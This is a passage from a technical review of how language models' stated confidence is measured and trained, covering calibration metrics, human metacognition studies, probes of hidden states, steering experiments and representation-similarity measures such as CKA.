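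Most confidence studies score one answer per question. λ is then zero when answers are grouped by question, because AUROC never compares two answers to the same question. Bulut shows that difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC in this setting. For 192,315 public answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, he used the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, usually just one, to predict whether each answer was right. This predictor did not use the text of the question or the answer, yet its AUROC was 0.873. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that scored 0.85 on attempts pooled across problems but was at chance among attempts at the same problem.

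However, a score near 0.5 within questions doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge of itself. A model that never learned who won a prize should give low confidence on every attempt to name the winner, but comparing attempts at the same question doesn't measure that self-knowledge. Scores within subjects do include it, but they also reflect finer differences in difficulty between questions. Studies therefore need both scores, along with a prediction of difficulty that doesn't use the model's own state.

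The table shows which scores each explanation can improve if the answers themselves stay the same.

| Score | Rescaling | Learned difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Yes | Yes |
| Brier score | Yes, through the calibration term | Yes, through both calibration and resolution |
| Pearson correlation | Yes, up to the ceiling set by resolution | Yes |
| Pooled AUROC | No | Yes |
| AUROC within subjects | No | Only through finer differences within a subject |
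| AUROC within questions | No | No |

A gain in ECE alone is therefore compatible with every explanation. To find out how much of the gain rescaling can explain, researchers can fit an adjustment to the original model's confidence values on one set of questions and test it on another. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's token scores by a fitted constant, is a common baseline of this kind.

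### When the answers change too

Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers, which makes calibration scores harder to compare. A model that always states 0.9 has an ECE of 0.30 when it is right 60% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 80%, ECE falls to 0.10, although its stated confidence hasn't changed. Asking both the original and the trained model to state their confidence in the same set of answers would remove this effect.

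Grading errors can also change calibration scores. Cacioli first used an automatic grader that compared each answer with a list of accepted ones. A comparison with human judgments showed that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, often because the right answer was part of a longer sentence. Correcting the grader raised one model's measured accuracy by 13.3 points, and its confidence, which had ranked as the most informative among four models, fell to third. Training that makes a model's answers shorter or longer could therefore appear to change its calibration when it has only changed how accurately the answers are graded.

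ECE can also miss large errors because it averages answers within groups. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.61, and 40% of them are right. It gives another 50 a confidence of 0.69, and 90% of those are right. In a single group from 0.6 to 0.7, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so ECE is 0. Splitting the group at 0.65 raises ECE to 0.21.

Narrower groups introduce a different error because each contains fewer answers. A perfectly calibrated model that states 0.5 will usually not get exactly five out of ten right. With ten answers in a group, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.12 between confidence and accuracy, compared with about 0.013 with a thousand answers. Training often changes how many different confidence values a model states, and so how many answers fall into each group, which can change ECE by itself. The Brier score avoids this problem because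 it doesn't use groups, but splitting it into its components requires them again.

### Correcting for task performance with meta-d′

AUROC also depends on how well the model does the task. Psychologists have studied this problem in people for decades, using signal detection theory, which models a choice between two options. The evidence on each trial is a number x drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is +d′/2 if one option is right and −d′/2 if the other is. The observer chooses according to the sign of x, and is more confident the further x is from zero. So d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well the observer can do the task.

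An ideal observer of this kind with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. With a d′ of 2, it is right 84% of the time, and the AUROC is 0.80. It uses all its evidence in both cases, so the difference in AUROC does not reflect a difference in how well it judges itself. *The future of metacognition research* criticizes AUROC for the same reason, and criticizes Pearson correlation for also depending on average confidence.

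Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right from wrong answers as well as the observed confidence does. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if the confidence reflects all the evidence behind the choice. An observer with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 has an M-ratio of 0.5.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model judged whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. On the last task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of either other model, but its M-ratio was only slightly higher, and Servajean and Servajean considered that difference inconclusive in practice. GPT-5 was therefore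 much better at the task but not clearly better at judging its own answers. All the M-ratios were between 0.5 and 1.

The method assumes a choice between two options. Its standard form also assumes normally distributed evidence with equal spread for both. Cacioli argues that the method has no clear meaning for open-ended questions. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options means calculating d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forces the M-ratio close to 1. Cacioli had published M-ratios for such questions and withdrew them for this reason.

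His replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the entropy of correctness, and I is the mutual information between correctness and confidence. For the 100 answers in the rescaling example, the measure is 0.34 both before and after rescaling, because changing the confidence assigned to a group doesn't change how much group membership reveals about correctness. In the learned-difficulty example, it is 0.30. The measure therefore excludes gains from rescaling, but it fully counts gains from knowing the subject.

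Meta-d′ also gives that credit when researchers compute it over mixed questions, because it corrects for a model's overall task performance but not for differences between questions. *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that the M-ratio still depends somewhat on task performance, and that a person's score varies considerably between tests. Even so, *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* found no clearly better alternative.

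### Training human confidence

Psychologists have argued over whether training improves people's self-judgment or only the numbers they report. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, trained 61 people online over eight sessions. On each trial, participants judged which of two images had brighter lines, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The program adjusted the brightness to keep accuracy near 75%, so better performance on the task couldn't explain an improvement in self-judgment. Participants earned points after every 27 trials. Twenty-nine were scored on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, calculated as one minus the Brier score, while the 32 controls were scored on the difficulty level they had reached.

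The trained group's calibration improved, while the controls' got slightly worse. The improvement also appeared on images the participants hadn't trained on and on a memory task. The trained group's M-ratio rose as well, though it was unclear whether it also rose on the memory task.

Average confidence had also risen, and that alone could have improved the calibration score. The scoring treated ratings of 1 to 4 as probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Someone who is right 75% of the time scores 0.64 by always answering "2" and 0.81 by always answering "3", although neither set of ratings distinguishes one answer from another. Carpenter and colleagues simulated such a shift and found that it raised calibration but lowered the M-ratio. They concluded that the training had improved self-judgment as well.

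Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. Nearly all of the rise in the M-ratio came between the test before training and the first training session. After that, the trained group improved no more than the controls. At that same point, participants began to earn rewards for accurate confidence, and the trained group learned that a "1" meant they were certain they were wrong, where before it could have meant a guess. People rarely feel certain that they have just made a mistake, so the new meaning pushed the trained group towards "3" and "4". Rouy and colleagues argue that using fewer ratings can raise the M-ratio artificially, because two levels are easier to apply consistently than four.

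The researchers repeated the experiment with rewards in every session and the same scale throughout. Participants' M-ratios did not rise more than those of the original control group, and the data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. But only 18 participants remained after exclusions, and their M-ratios may have started too high to improve much. The confound the researchers identified also matters for language models. If the confidence scale is explained to the trained model but not to the original, some of the apparent gain may come from the explanation.

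A much larger study also found a change in bias without a change in discrimination. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, asked 443 people whether a grid contained more Xs or Os, and told about half of them after each trial whether they were right. Meta-d′ was 1.23 with feedback and 1.33 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. People's average confidence matched their ability better with feedback. The correlation between the two across participants was 0.27 with feedback and 0.006 without. This benefit disappeared when they moved to a similar task with coloured circles and no feedback. In a second experiment, 60 people completed 3,500 trials each over seven days, and feedback again did not improve meta-d′.

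In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, participants became less underconfident over the experiment whether or not they received feedback, which is why a trained group needs a control group.

Haddara and Rahnev's results don't settle the dispute over Carpenter and colleagues' method, because Haddara and Rahnev told participants only whether each answer was right and didn't reward accurate confidence. They also tested only simple visual judgments. Still, these studies give much stronger evidence that training changes how high people set their confidence than that it helps them recognise their own errors.

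## Was the information about correctness already there before training?

A readout change can explain the improvement only if, before confidence training, the model's hidden states already separate right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. One sign of this comes from the ConfTuner experiments, where training a new output layer on a frozen Llama raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.66. The frozen hidden states must therefore have held information that was missing from the model's original stated confidence. Probes can test this more directly.

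### Probes against stated confidence

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested three models on forecasting questions about real events, such as which court would hold a particular hearing. Eternis-Forecaster 8B had already been through reinforcement learning for forecasting, while Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air are general-purpose models. Most prompts included news articles. The probes used the model's hidden states over the prompt and its written reasoning to predict whether its final answer would be right.

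| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

Rescaling could account for the forecaster's gain, as explained earlier. But the GLM probes also rank answers better, by about 0.1, and rescaling can't explain that unless the models rounded their numbers heavily.

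Some of that advantage may come from answers or probabilities the model had already written in its reasoning. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer there. On the 423 responses with a usable stated probability and no draft, the probe's AUROC was higher by 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.111. GLM-4.5-Air sometimes wrote a probability in the middle of its reasoning. With those responses excluded, its probe still led by 0.110, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149. The GLM-4.5-Air result is the best evidence in the study for a signal that is missing from the stated probability.

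The same researchers tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. A probe on the hidden state just before the final answer reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the model's token probabilities. They then trained a copy with DCPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. For this copy, the probe reached 0.929 and the token probabilities 0.865. The probe's small improvement isn't good evidence that training changed the model's representations of correctness, because DCPO also trains the model to solve problems, and the two versions gave different answers. Some of the probe's training questions also came from the same pool as DCPO's.

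### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar propose that a model's stated confidence doesn't follow its internal signal of accuracy because the two occupy different directions in the hidden states. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on question sets covering competition mathematics (MATH), academic subjects (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

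One prompt asked the model only for an answer. Another told it not to answer and asked how confident it was that it could answer correctly. A linear probe used the hidden state at the end of the first prompt to predict how often the model would get the question right over 50 attempts. A second probe used the second prompt to predict the confidence the model would state. In the base version of Qwen, which has only been pre-trained, the best probes explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on held-out questions.

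The weights of a linear probe define a direction, and the cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For these two probes, the similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that stated confidence is poor because the model fails to read out the information it needs, which it already contains.

Perpendicular directions alone don't establish this. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the covariance between the probes' readings is

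cov(w₁·h, w₂·h) = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂

which can be large even when w₁·w₂ = 0. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each equal to the same signal plus its own noise, and the noise has a quarter of the signal's variance. One probe reads the first number and the other reads the second. Their directions are at right angles, but their readings have a correlation of 0.8.

For a stronger test, Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy from the hidden states. A new probe for stated confidence still had 96 to 99% of the original probe's predictive power. When they instead removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96% of its power. The strongest correlation between combinations of the two sets of directions was 0.40. The two signals are therefore mostly but not entirely separate in this model.

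Miao and Ungar also report that the hidden-state directions for confidence and accuracy align less well when the model is asked to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response. For each prompt, they computed the confidence direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low stated confidence from the average for high, and they computed the accuracy direction the same way. The cosine similarity between the two was up to 0.26 with the prompt that asked only for confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 with a joint prompt. They call this "reasoning contamination", but their joint prompt asked for the confidence before the solution, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The reasoning itself therefore could not have changed the directions, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

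The researchers added the confidence direction to the hidden states at different strengths to show that it affects the stated number. On MATH, Llama's average confidence moved from 18% to 86%. A direction computed from MATH also worked on the other three question sets, and directions from the base models worked on the instruction-tuned ones. They had built the direction from eleven prompts that pushed the model towards different confidence levels, including one that told it to stay below 20 for most problems. The direction may therefore represent how high a number the model is about to write, regardless of whether it can answer.

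Their last experiment connected the two signals by hand. The accuracy probe estimated the chance of a right answer for each MATH question, and the researchers set the steering strength so that the model's stated confidence would roughly match that estimate. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. But the probe had learned to make these estimates from labelled examples, and printing them directly would have worked as well. The gain shows that the hidden states predict accuracy and that steering can set the stated confidence, but not that the model has a mechanism connecting the two or that fine-tuning would create one.

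### How a model arrives at its stated number

Kumaran and colleagues started with the model's stated confidence and traced it back to its source. The model could work out its confidence only when asked, or it could form an estimate while answering, store it, and retrieve it later.

Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and TriviaQA. The prompt contained the question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a colon, after which the model gave one of several confidence classes. Each position in a language model receives information only from earlier positions, so at the line break the model has the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If changing the hidden state there changes the rating, the model must have formed something relevant to confidence before the request.

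The four interventions described earlier all had an effect at the line break, and all had it in earlier layers than at the colon.

| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Colon before the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Moves confidence up or down, most at layers 21–25 | Same effect, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching | Restores part of the lost confidence, most at layer 25 | Restores nearly all of it, after layer 30 |
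| Noising | Partly disrupts the rating, most at layer 25 | Partly disrupts it, after layer 30 |
| Swapping | Moves confidence towards that of the other question, most at layer 26 | Same effect, in later layers |

For the patching test, the researchers first replaced the model's input for every answer token with an average over other questions. This erased the answer, and confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at a single position and layer. Restoring the state at the colon in a late layer is bound to bring confidence back, because the model computes its rating directly from that state. Restoring the state at the line break brought confidence back partially, which is more informative because the answer tokens were still corrupted.

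The position right after the line break served as a control. It was just as close to the answer, but none of the interventions had an effect there. Interventions on the token just before the answer also failed, although the model computes the first word of its answer from that token's hidden state. In a control for the swaps, inserting a state from another high-confidence question into a high-confidence case changed little, so the swaps' effect wasn't just damage from inserting another question's content.

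Kumaran and colleagues then traced the information's route by blocking attention, the operation that carries information from earlier positions to later ones. When they stopped the colon from attending to the question and the answer, the first token of the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in the control. The model therefore wasn't retrieving the information directly from its answer at the last moment. But cutting the link from the line break to the colon also had no effect with the original prompt. The information may have travelled through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between them.

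With a much shorter prompt, cutting that link changed up to 21% of ratings, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Cutting the link from the answer to the line break changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. This order of layers is consistent with the model forming an estimate from the answer, storing it at the line break, and retrieving it for the rating. But about four in five ratings stayed the same after either cut, so the stored estimate can't be the only source. Kumaran and colleagues likewise describe it as the main route among several. Most of the pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and in the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, adding noise at the line break alone had little effect, apparently because the long reasoning provided other routes.

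The hidden state at the line break contains information beyond token probabilities. It explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities explained 10%. However, the extra information did not make stated confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average token probability.

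These results show that the model already uses an evaluation of its answer when it states its confidence, before any confidence training. A readout failure could therefore mean that the model converts this evaluation into a number poorly, even though the two are connected. Later gains could come from a more informative evaluation or from a better conversion.

### A circuit for high confidence

The conversion seems to be at fault in at least some smaller models. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that raise stated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers measured its tendency to give high ratings as the average token score of six high ratings minus the average score of six low ones. They then replaced the model's wrong answers with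 the right ones.

In some cases this made the model less confident. The researchers used those cases to find the circuit, the set of connections between components that produced the original high confidence. They estimated how much each connection contributed and kept the top 3,000, less than 0.6% of the total. These alone reproduced more than 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74 to 79% of the model's leaning towards high numbers. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the top ten were the same across the question sets they compared.

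Further tests showed that replacing a wrong answer with the right one does not isolate a signal of correctness. On one question set, the right answer lowered Qwen's leaning toward high confidence by 8.50, a plausible wrong answer by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase of similar length by 8.68. The circuit favours high confidence in whatever the model answered. Cases in which the right answer raised confidence led to a different circuit, which shared none of the first one's top ten components. If these models have a signal of correctness that affects their ratings, it probably lies outside the circuit that inflates them.

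Weakening the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best steering strength cut ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. But Zhao and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its stated confidence using a fitted S-shaped curve. Platt scaling did better than steering in all four settings they compared.

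| Setting | ECE before | Platt scaling | Best intervention on the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.103 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.074 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.088 |

Editing a model's internals can therefore produce a gain that looks just like rescaling. It can even make the confidence ratings less informative. On PopQA, raising the steering strength for Llama from 0.5 to 0.6 cut ECE from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same, so the Brier score's uncertainty term was too. If the calibration error shrank, as the ECE suggests, resolution must have fallen, meaning that the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

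### What a probe can learn by itself

The evidence that models hold a signal of correctness that they don't report comes mostly from probes, which are trained classifiers that can learn to predict the labels themselves. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can fit almost any labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 examples. Researchers therefore score probes on new questions, but this isn't always enough.

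In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes that predict grammar from hidden states. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label, since the labels have no other pattern. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. High accuracy with low selectivity is weak evidence that the hidden states encode grammar.

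A comparable control for confidence would give each subject or question template a random label and keep it fixed between training and testing. A high score would show that the probe can identify the subject or template and memorise its label, which is all it needs to learn how difficult each one is. Sarfati and colleagues used a simpler control in the mathematics experiment. They trained probes on random correctness labels or on hidden states shuffled between answers, and these probes scored at chance. This rules out a fault in the evaluation, but shuffling also destroys any link between difficulty and correctness, so the control can't distinguish a difficulty signal from a correctness signal.

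Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that the most useful comparison for a probe is with everything one can predict without looking inside the model. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for logical structures missing from the probe's training data.

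Most of this seemingly hidden knowledge was already in the output. The score for "YES" minus the score for "NO" had an AUROC of 0.887. The difference was always positive, so the model always chose "YES". Subtracting a constant of about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8B model, the probe's advantage over the score difference was only 0.008. Studies of stated confidence therefore need to compare a probe with the probabilities the model gives to every possible number, as well as with the number it writes.

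When the models had to write the conclusion themselves, the probes on their hidden states did worse than a classifier that used only visible features of the answer. For the 4B model under strict grading, a classifier using ten such features, including length and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models' wrong answers were often fragments, so errors were easy to detect from the text alone. Errors in longer answers from a stronger model may be harder to detect this way.

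### A signal of difficulty

A probe may be measuring how hard the question is rather than whether the answer is correct, and the design of several studies makes this likely. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe uses only the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model answers. It therefore gives one score per question, and its AUROC among answers to the same question would be exactly 0.5. The probe could have learned to recognise hard mathematics problems, in which case training the model's stated confidence to match the probe's score might only teach the model to report estimated difficulty.

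The forecasting probes have a similar problem. For Eternis-Forecaster, probes at the end of the prompt already reached an AUROC of about 0.76, the same as the best probe after the reasoning. The prompt contains a strong clue to whether the model will be right. When the news articles mentioned the right answer, the model was right 86 to 94% of the time, compared with 26 to 33% when they didn't. If one prompt in eight mentioned it, and the model was right 90% of the time with the mention and 30% without, overall accuracy would be 37.5%, close to the 37% observed. A probe that detected only whether the right answer was mentioned would then have an AUROC of 0.64. A reader of the prompt can't be sure which mentioned answer is right, but can often tell whether an article settles the question.

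Comparison with another model's hidden states is a better test, since those reflect how hard a question is but not the first model's state. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Probes trained on a model's own hidden states generally predicted its correctness no better than probes trained on another model's. The exception was Gemma on factual questions, where its own hidden states did slightly better, but they were also unusually good at predicting the other models' correctness.

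On about 80% of factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong, which could hide a signal specific to one model. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden states then had a small advantage on factual questions but none on mathematics. In a version that added the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. It was close to zero in early layers and grew in later ones, which would fit a signal of whether the model had recalled a fact.

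These probes also read only the question, so they can't rule out a stronger signal that appears after the model answers, such as the one Kumaran and colleagues found at the line break. But they show that a high AUROC over mixed questions is weak evidence that a model has private information about its own errors.

### Signals that don't transfer or aren't used

A hidden state can contain information about an error without revealing whether the final answer is wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong result in an early step of multi-step arithmetic problems. In all five model variants they tested, a linear probe distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 0.98. The same probe was close to chance at predicting which altered problems would end in a wrong answer. Confidence should track the chance that the final answer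 is correct, and estimating that chance is a different task from detecting a bad step.

How well truth probes work also depends heavily on the data. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Servedio and colleagues tested how well hidden states encode whether a statement is factual. Most of their scores for individual layers of Llama and OPT models lie between about 0.5 and 0.65. In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier result, probes that had seemed accurate failed when negations were added. Training can draw on a confidence signal for all kinds of questions only if the signal holds up across such changes in the data, and a high score on one question set doesn't show that it does.

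Information can also be present in places where the model doesn't use it. Kumaran and colleagues used a probe to read correctness from the position after the line break. Steering and patching at that position did not change the model's stated rating, so the information found there was not a cause of the rating.

Interventions can test whether a model's stated confidence depends on information about correctness, but so far they have mostly established what controls stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues and Miao and Ungar both derived their steering directions by comparing high and low stated confidence rather than right and wrong answers. To connect correctness to confidence, researchers would have to find a direction that separates right from wrong answers to questions of similar difficulty, remove it from the hidden states, and see whether stated confidence becomes less accurate.

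A null result in that test on the original model wouldn't rule out a later readout change, because such a change would bring an unused signal into use. Comparing the test's results before and after training is more informative. If removing the old direction has no effect on the original model's stated confidence but undoes the trained model's improvement in calibration, training has connected stated confidence to a signal that was already there.

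## What changes inside the model when it is trained to state confidence?

Guo and colleagues compared the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions, before and after confidence training. They trained it by reinforcement learning with the same reward as RLCR. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 receives a reward of −0.81, while the same answer with a confidence of 0.2 receives −0.04. In their approximation of a small training step, with η set to 1, one step cuts the odds of the high-confidence response relative to the low-confidence one by more than half.

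On the main test, accuracy rose slightly, from 0.345 to 0.358, while ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The starting ECE looks too low, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and that gap was 0.523 before training. The two figures were probably calculated using different ways of grading answers. The Brier score, which fell from 0.504 to 0.166, doesn't have this inconsistency. A model that stated a confidence of 0.358 for every answer would have scored 0.230, which is worse, so the trained model's confidence must also separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

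Guo and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones on a different test, 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Exact-match accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| P(True) | 24.4% | 0.340 | 39.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
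| Adaptive temperature scaling | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| Supervised training, continuous target | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Supervised training, four levels | 22.4% | 0.204 | 8.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Adaptive temperature scaling sets a separate temperature for each answer from features such as its length. Both kinds of temperature scaling lowered ECE but left most wrong answers with confidence above 0.5. Guo and colleagues conclude that rescaling can't explain their gains.

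The comparison is weaker than it looks because temperature scaling can only divide the log-odds of a confidence, log(p/(1 − p)), by a positive number. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.2, and dividing 2.2 by any positive number leaves it above zero, so the scaled confidence stays above 0.5. Temperature scaling therefore can't produce the low confidences that suit a model that is right a quarter of the time. (The reported drop from 88.5% to 69.4% must come from something else, such as rounding.) Platt scaling also adds a constant, so it could turn 0.9 into 0.25. Even a model that always gave a confidence of 0.25 would do well in the last two columns of the table.

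Repeated sampling gives better evidence of a change beyond rescaling. Guo and colleagues measured how often the model got each question right over many attempts. The correlation between this pass rate and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.180 to 0.524 after training. When they averaged the stated confidence over the attempts, the correlation rose from 0.311 to 0.561, so noise in individual confidence statements explains part of the original model's low correlation. The spread of stated confidence across attempts at the same question also fell by about half, from 0.121 to 0.062. But uneven rescaling can raise a correlation too, and because the pass rate is measured per question rather than per answer, a model that had learned only which questions are hard could show the same improvement.

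Within each of five question sets, the model's average confidence was 0.155 to 0.361 higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so it had learned more than which set a question came from. But it adjusted poorly to the sets themselves. On TriviaQA, it was right 68% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 0.48. It had gone from overconfident to underconfident, and ECE barely improved, from 0.242 to 0.211.

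### Where the two versions differ

To find where training had acted, Guo and colleagues gave both versions the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token at every position. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL = Σₜ P(t) · log [P(t) / Q(t)]

Here P and Q are the probabilities that the two versions give to token t. The divergence was large at the digits of the confidence number and small at a typical reasoning token. The probabilities for the label "Confidence:" hardly changed. Reasoning tokens still accounted for most of the total divergence because there were so many of them.

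This pattern shows that training didn't greatly change how the model writes its reasoning. But we can't use it to choose among the four explanations. The training rewarded better confidence numbers, so all four predict a large divergence where the model writes its confidence number.

A second method, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. Guo and colleagues used it at the confidence number and grouped the digits into low, middle and high. In the original model, most of the probability ended up on high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted probability towards low digits for low-confidence errors, and probability for right answers was no longer concentrated on the highest digit. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that a late stage of the network now translates an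 existing signal more selectively.

Part of the pattern is unavoidable, however, because the last hidden state determines the number the model outputs. For errors with a low stated confidence, the logit lens has to show low digits at the last layer. The logit lens also detects information only once it takes the form of a preference for certain tokens, so in either version of the model it would miss an error signal that the output matrix ignores.

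The third measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs and equals 1 if the arrangements are identical. For stated confidence, CKA between the original and trained model stayed close to 1 at every layer. Guo and colleagues infer that training sharpened a structure the model already had and didn't require a new representation.

Guo and colleagues contrast this with a second model, which they trained to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. The model earned 5 points for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. For this model, CKA fell progressively in the late layers. The weights of the two models had changed by similar amounts and in similar places, so the size of the update can't explain the difference.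 They conclude that writing the marker, unlike stating confidence, required a new internal state.

The marker model learned more than how to mark uncertainty. Its training included a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning. Its average accuracy on factual questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, and the share of its responses with a proper final answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Any of this could have altered its late layers. Late layers also tend to change most in other kinds of fine-tuning. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest drops in CKA in late layers across four models and all the tasks it tested.

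### What a CKA near 1 can hide

Suppose researchers run both versions of a model on the same n inputs and collect the hidden states in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input and the average row subtracted. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) points out, CKA doesn't change if training rotates all the hidden states together, however far each one moves. This is useful, since a rotation loses no information. A bigger problem for studies of confidence is that CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which hidden states vary most.

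One can describe hidden states by their principal components, a set of perpendicular directions ordered by how much the states vary along them. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what happens to CKA when noise of the same variance replaces a single component k. If λᵢ is the variance along component i, then

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

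Because the variances are squared, small components barely affect CKA. For example, if hidden states have ten components that each hold 9.9% of the variance and an eleventh that holds 1%, replacing the eleventh with noise still gives a CKA of 0.999. CKA would also be 0.999 if training turned that component from noise into a clear signal of whether the answer is right. A probe on it might then go from chance to near-perfect separation, and this would be exactly the kind of representational change in question.

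The problem also appears in real networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. CKA didn't detect a change until they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe for whether a film review was positive had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Another measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, is the difference that remains after rotating one set of hidden states to match the other as closely as possible. It detected a change after they had deleted about 85% of the components, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

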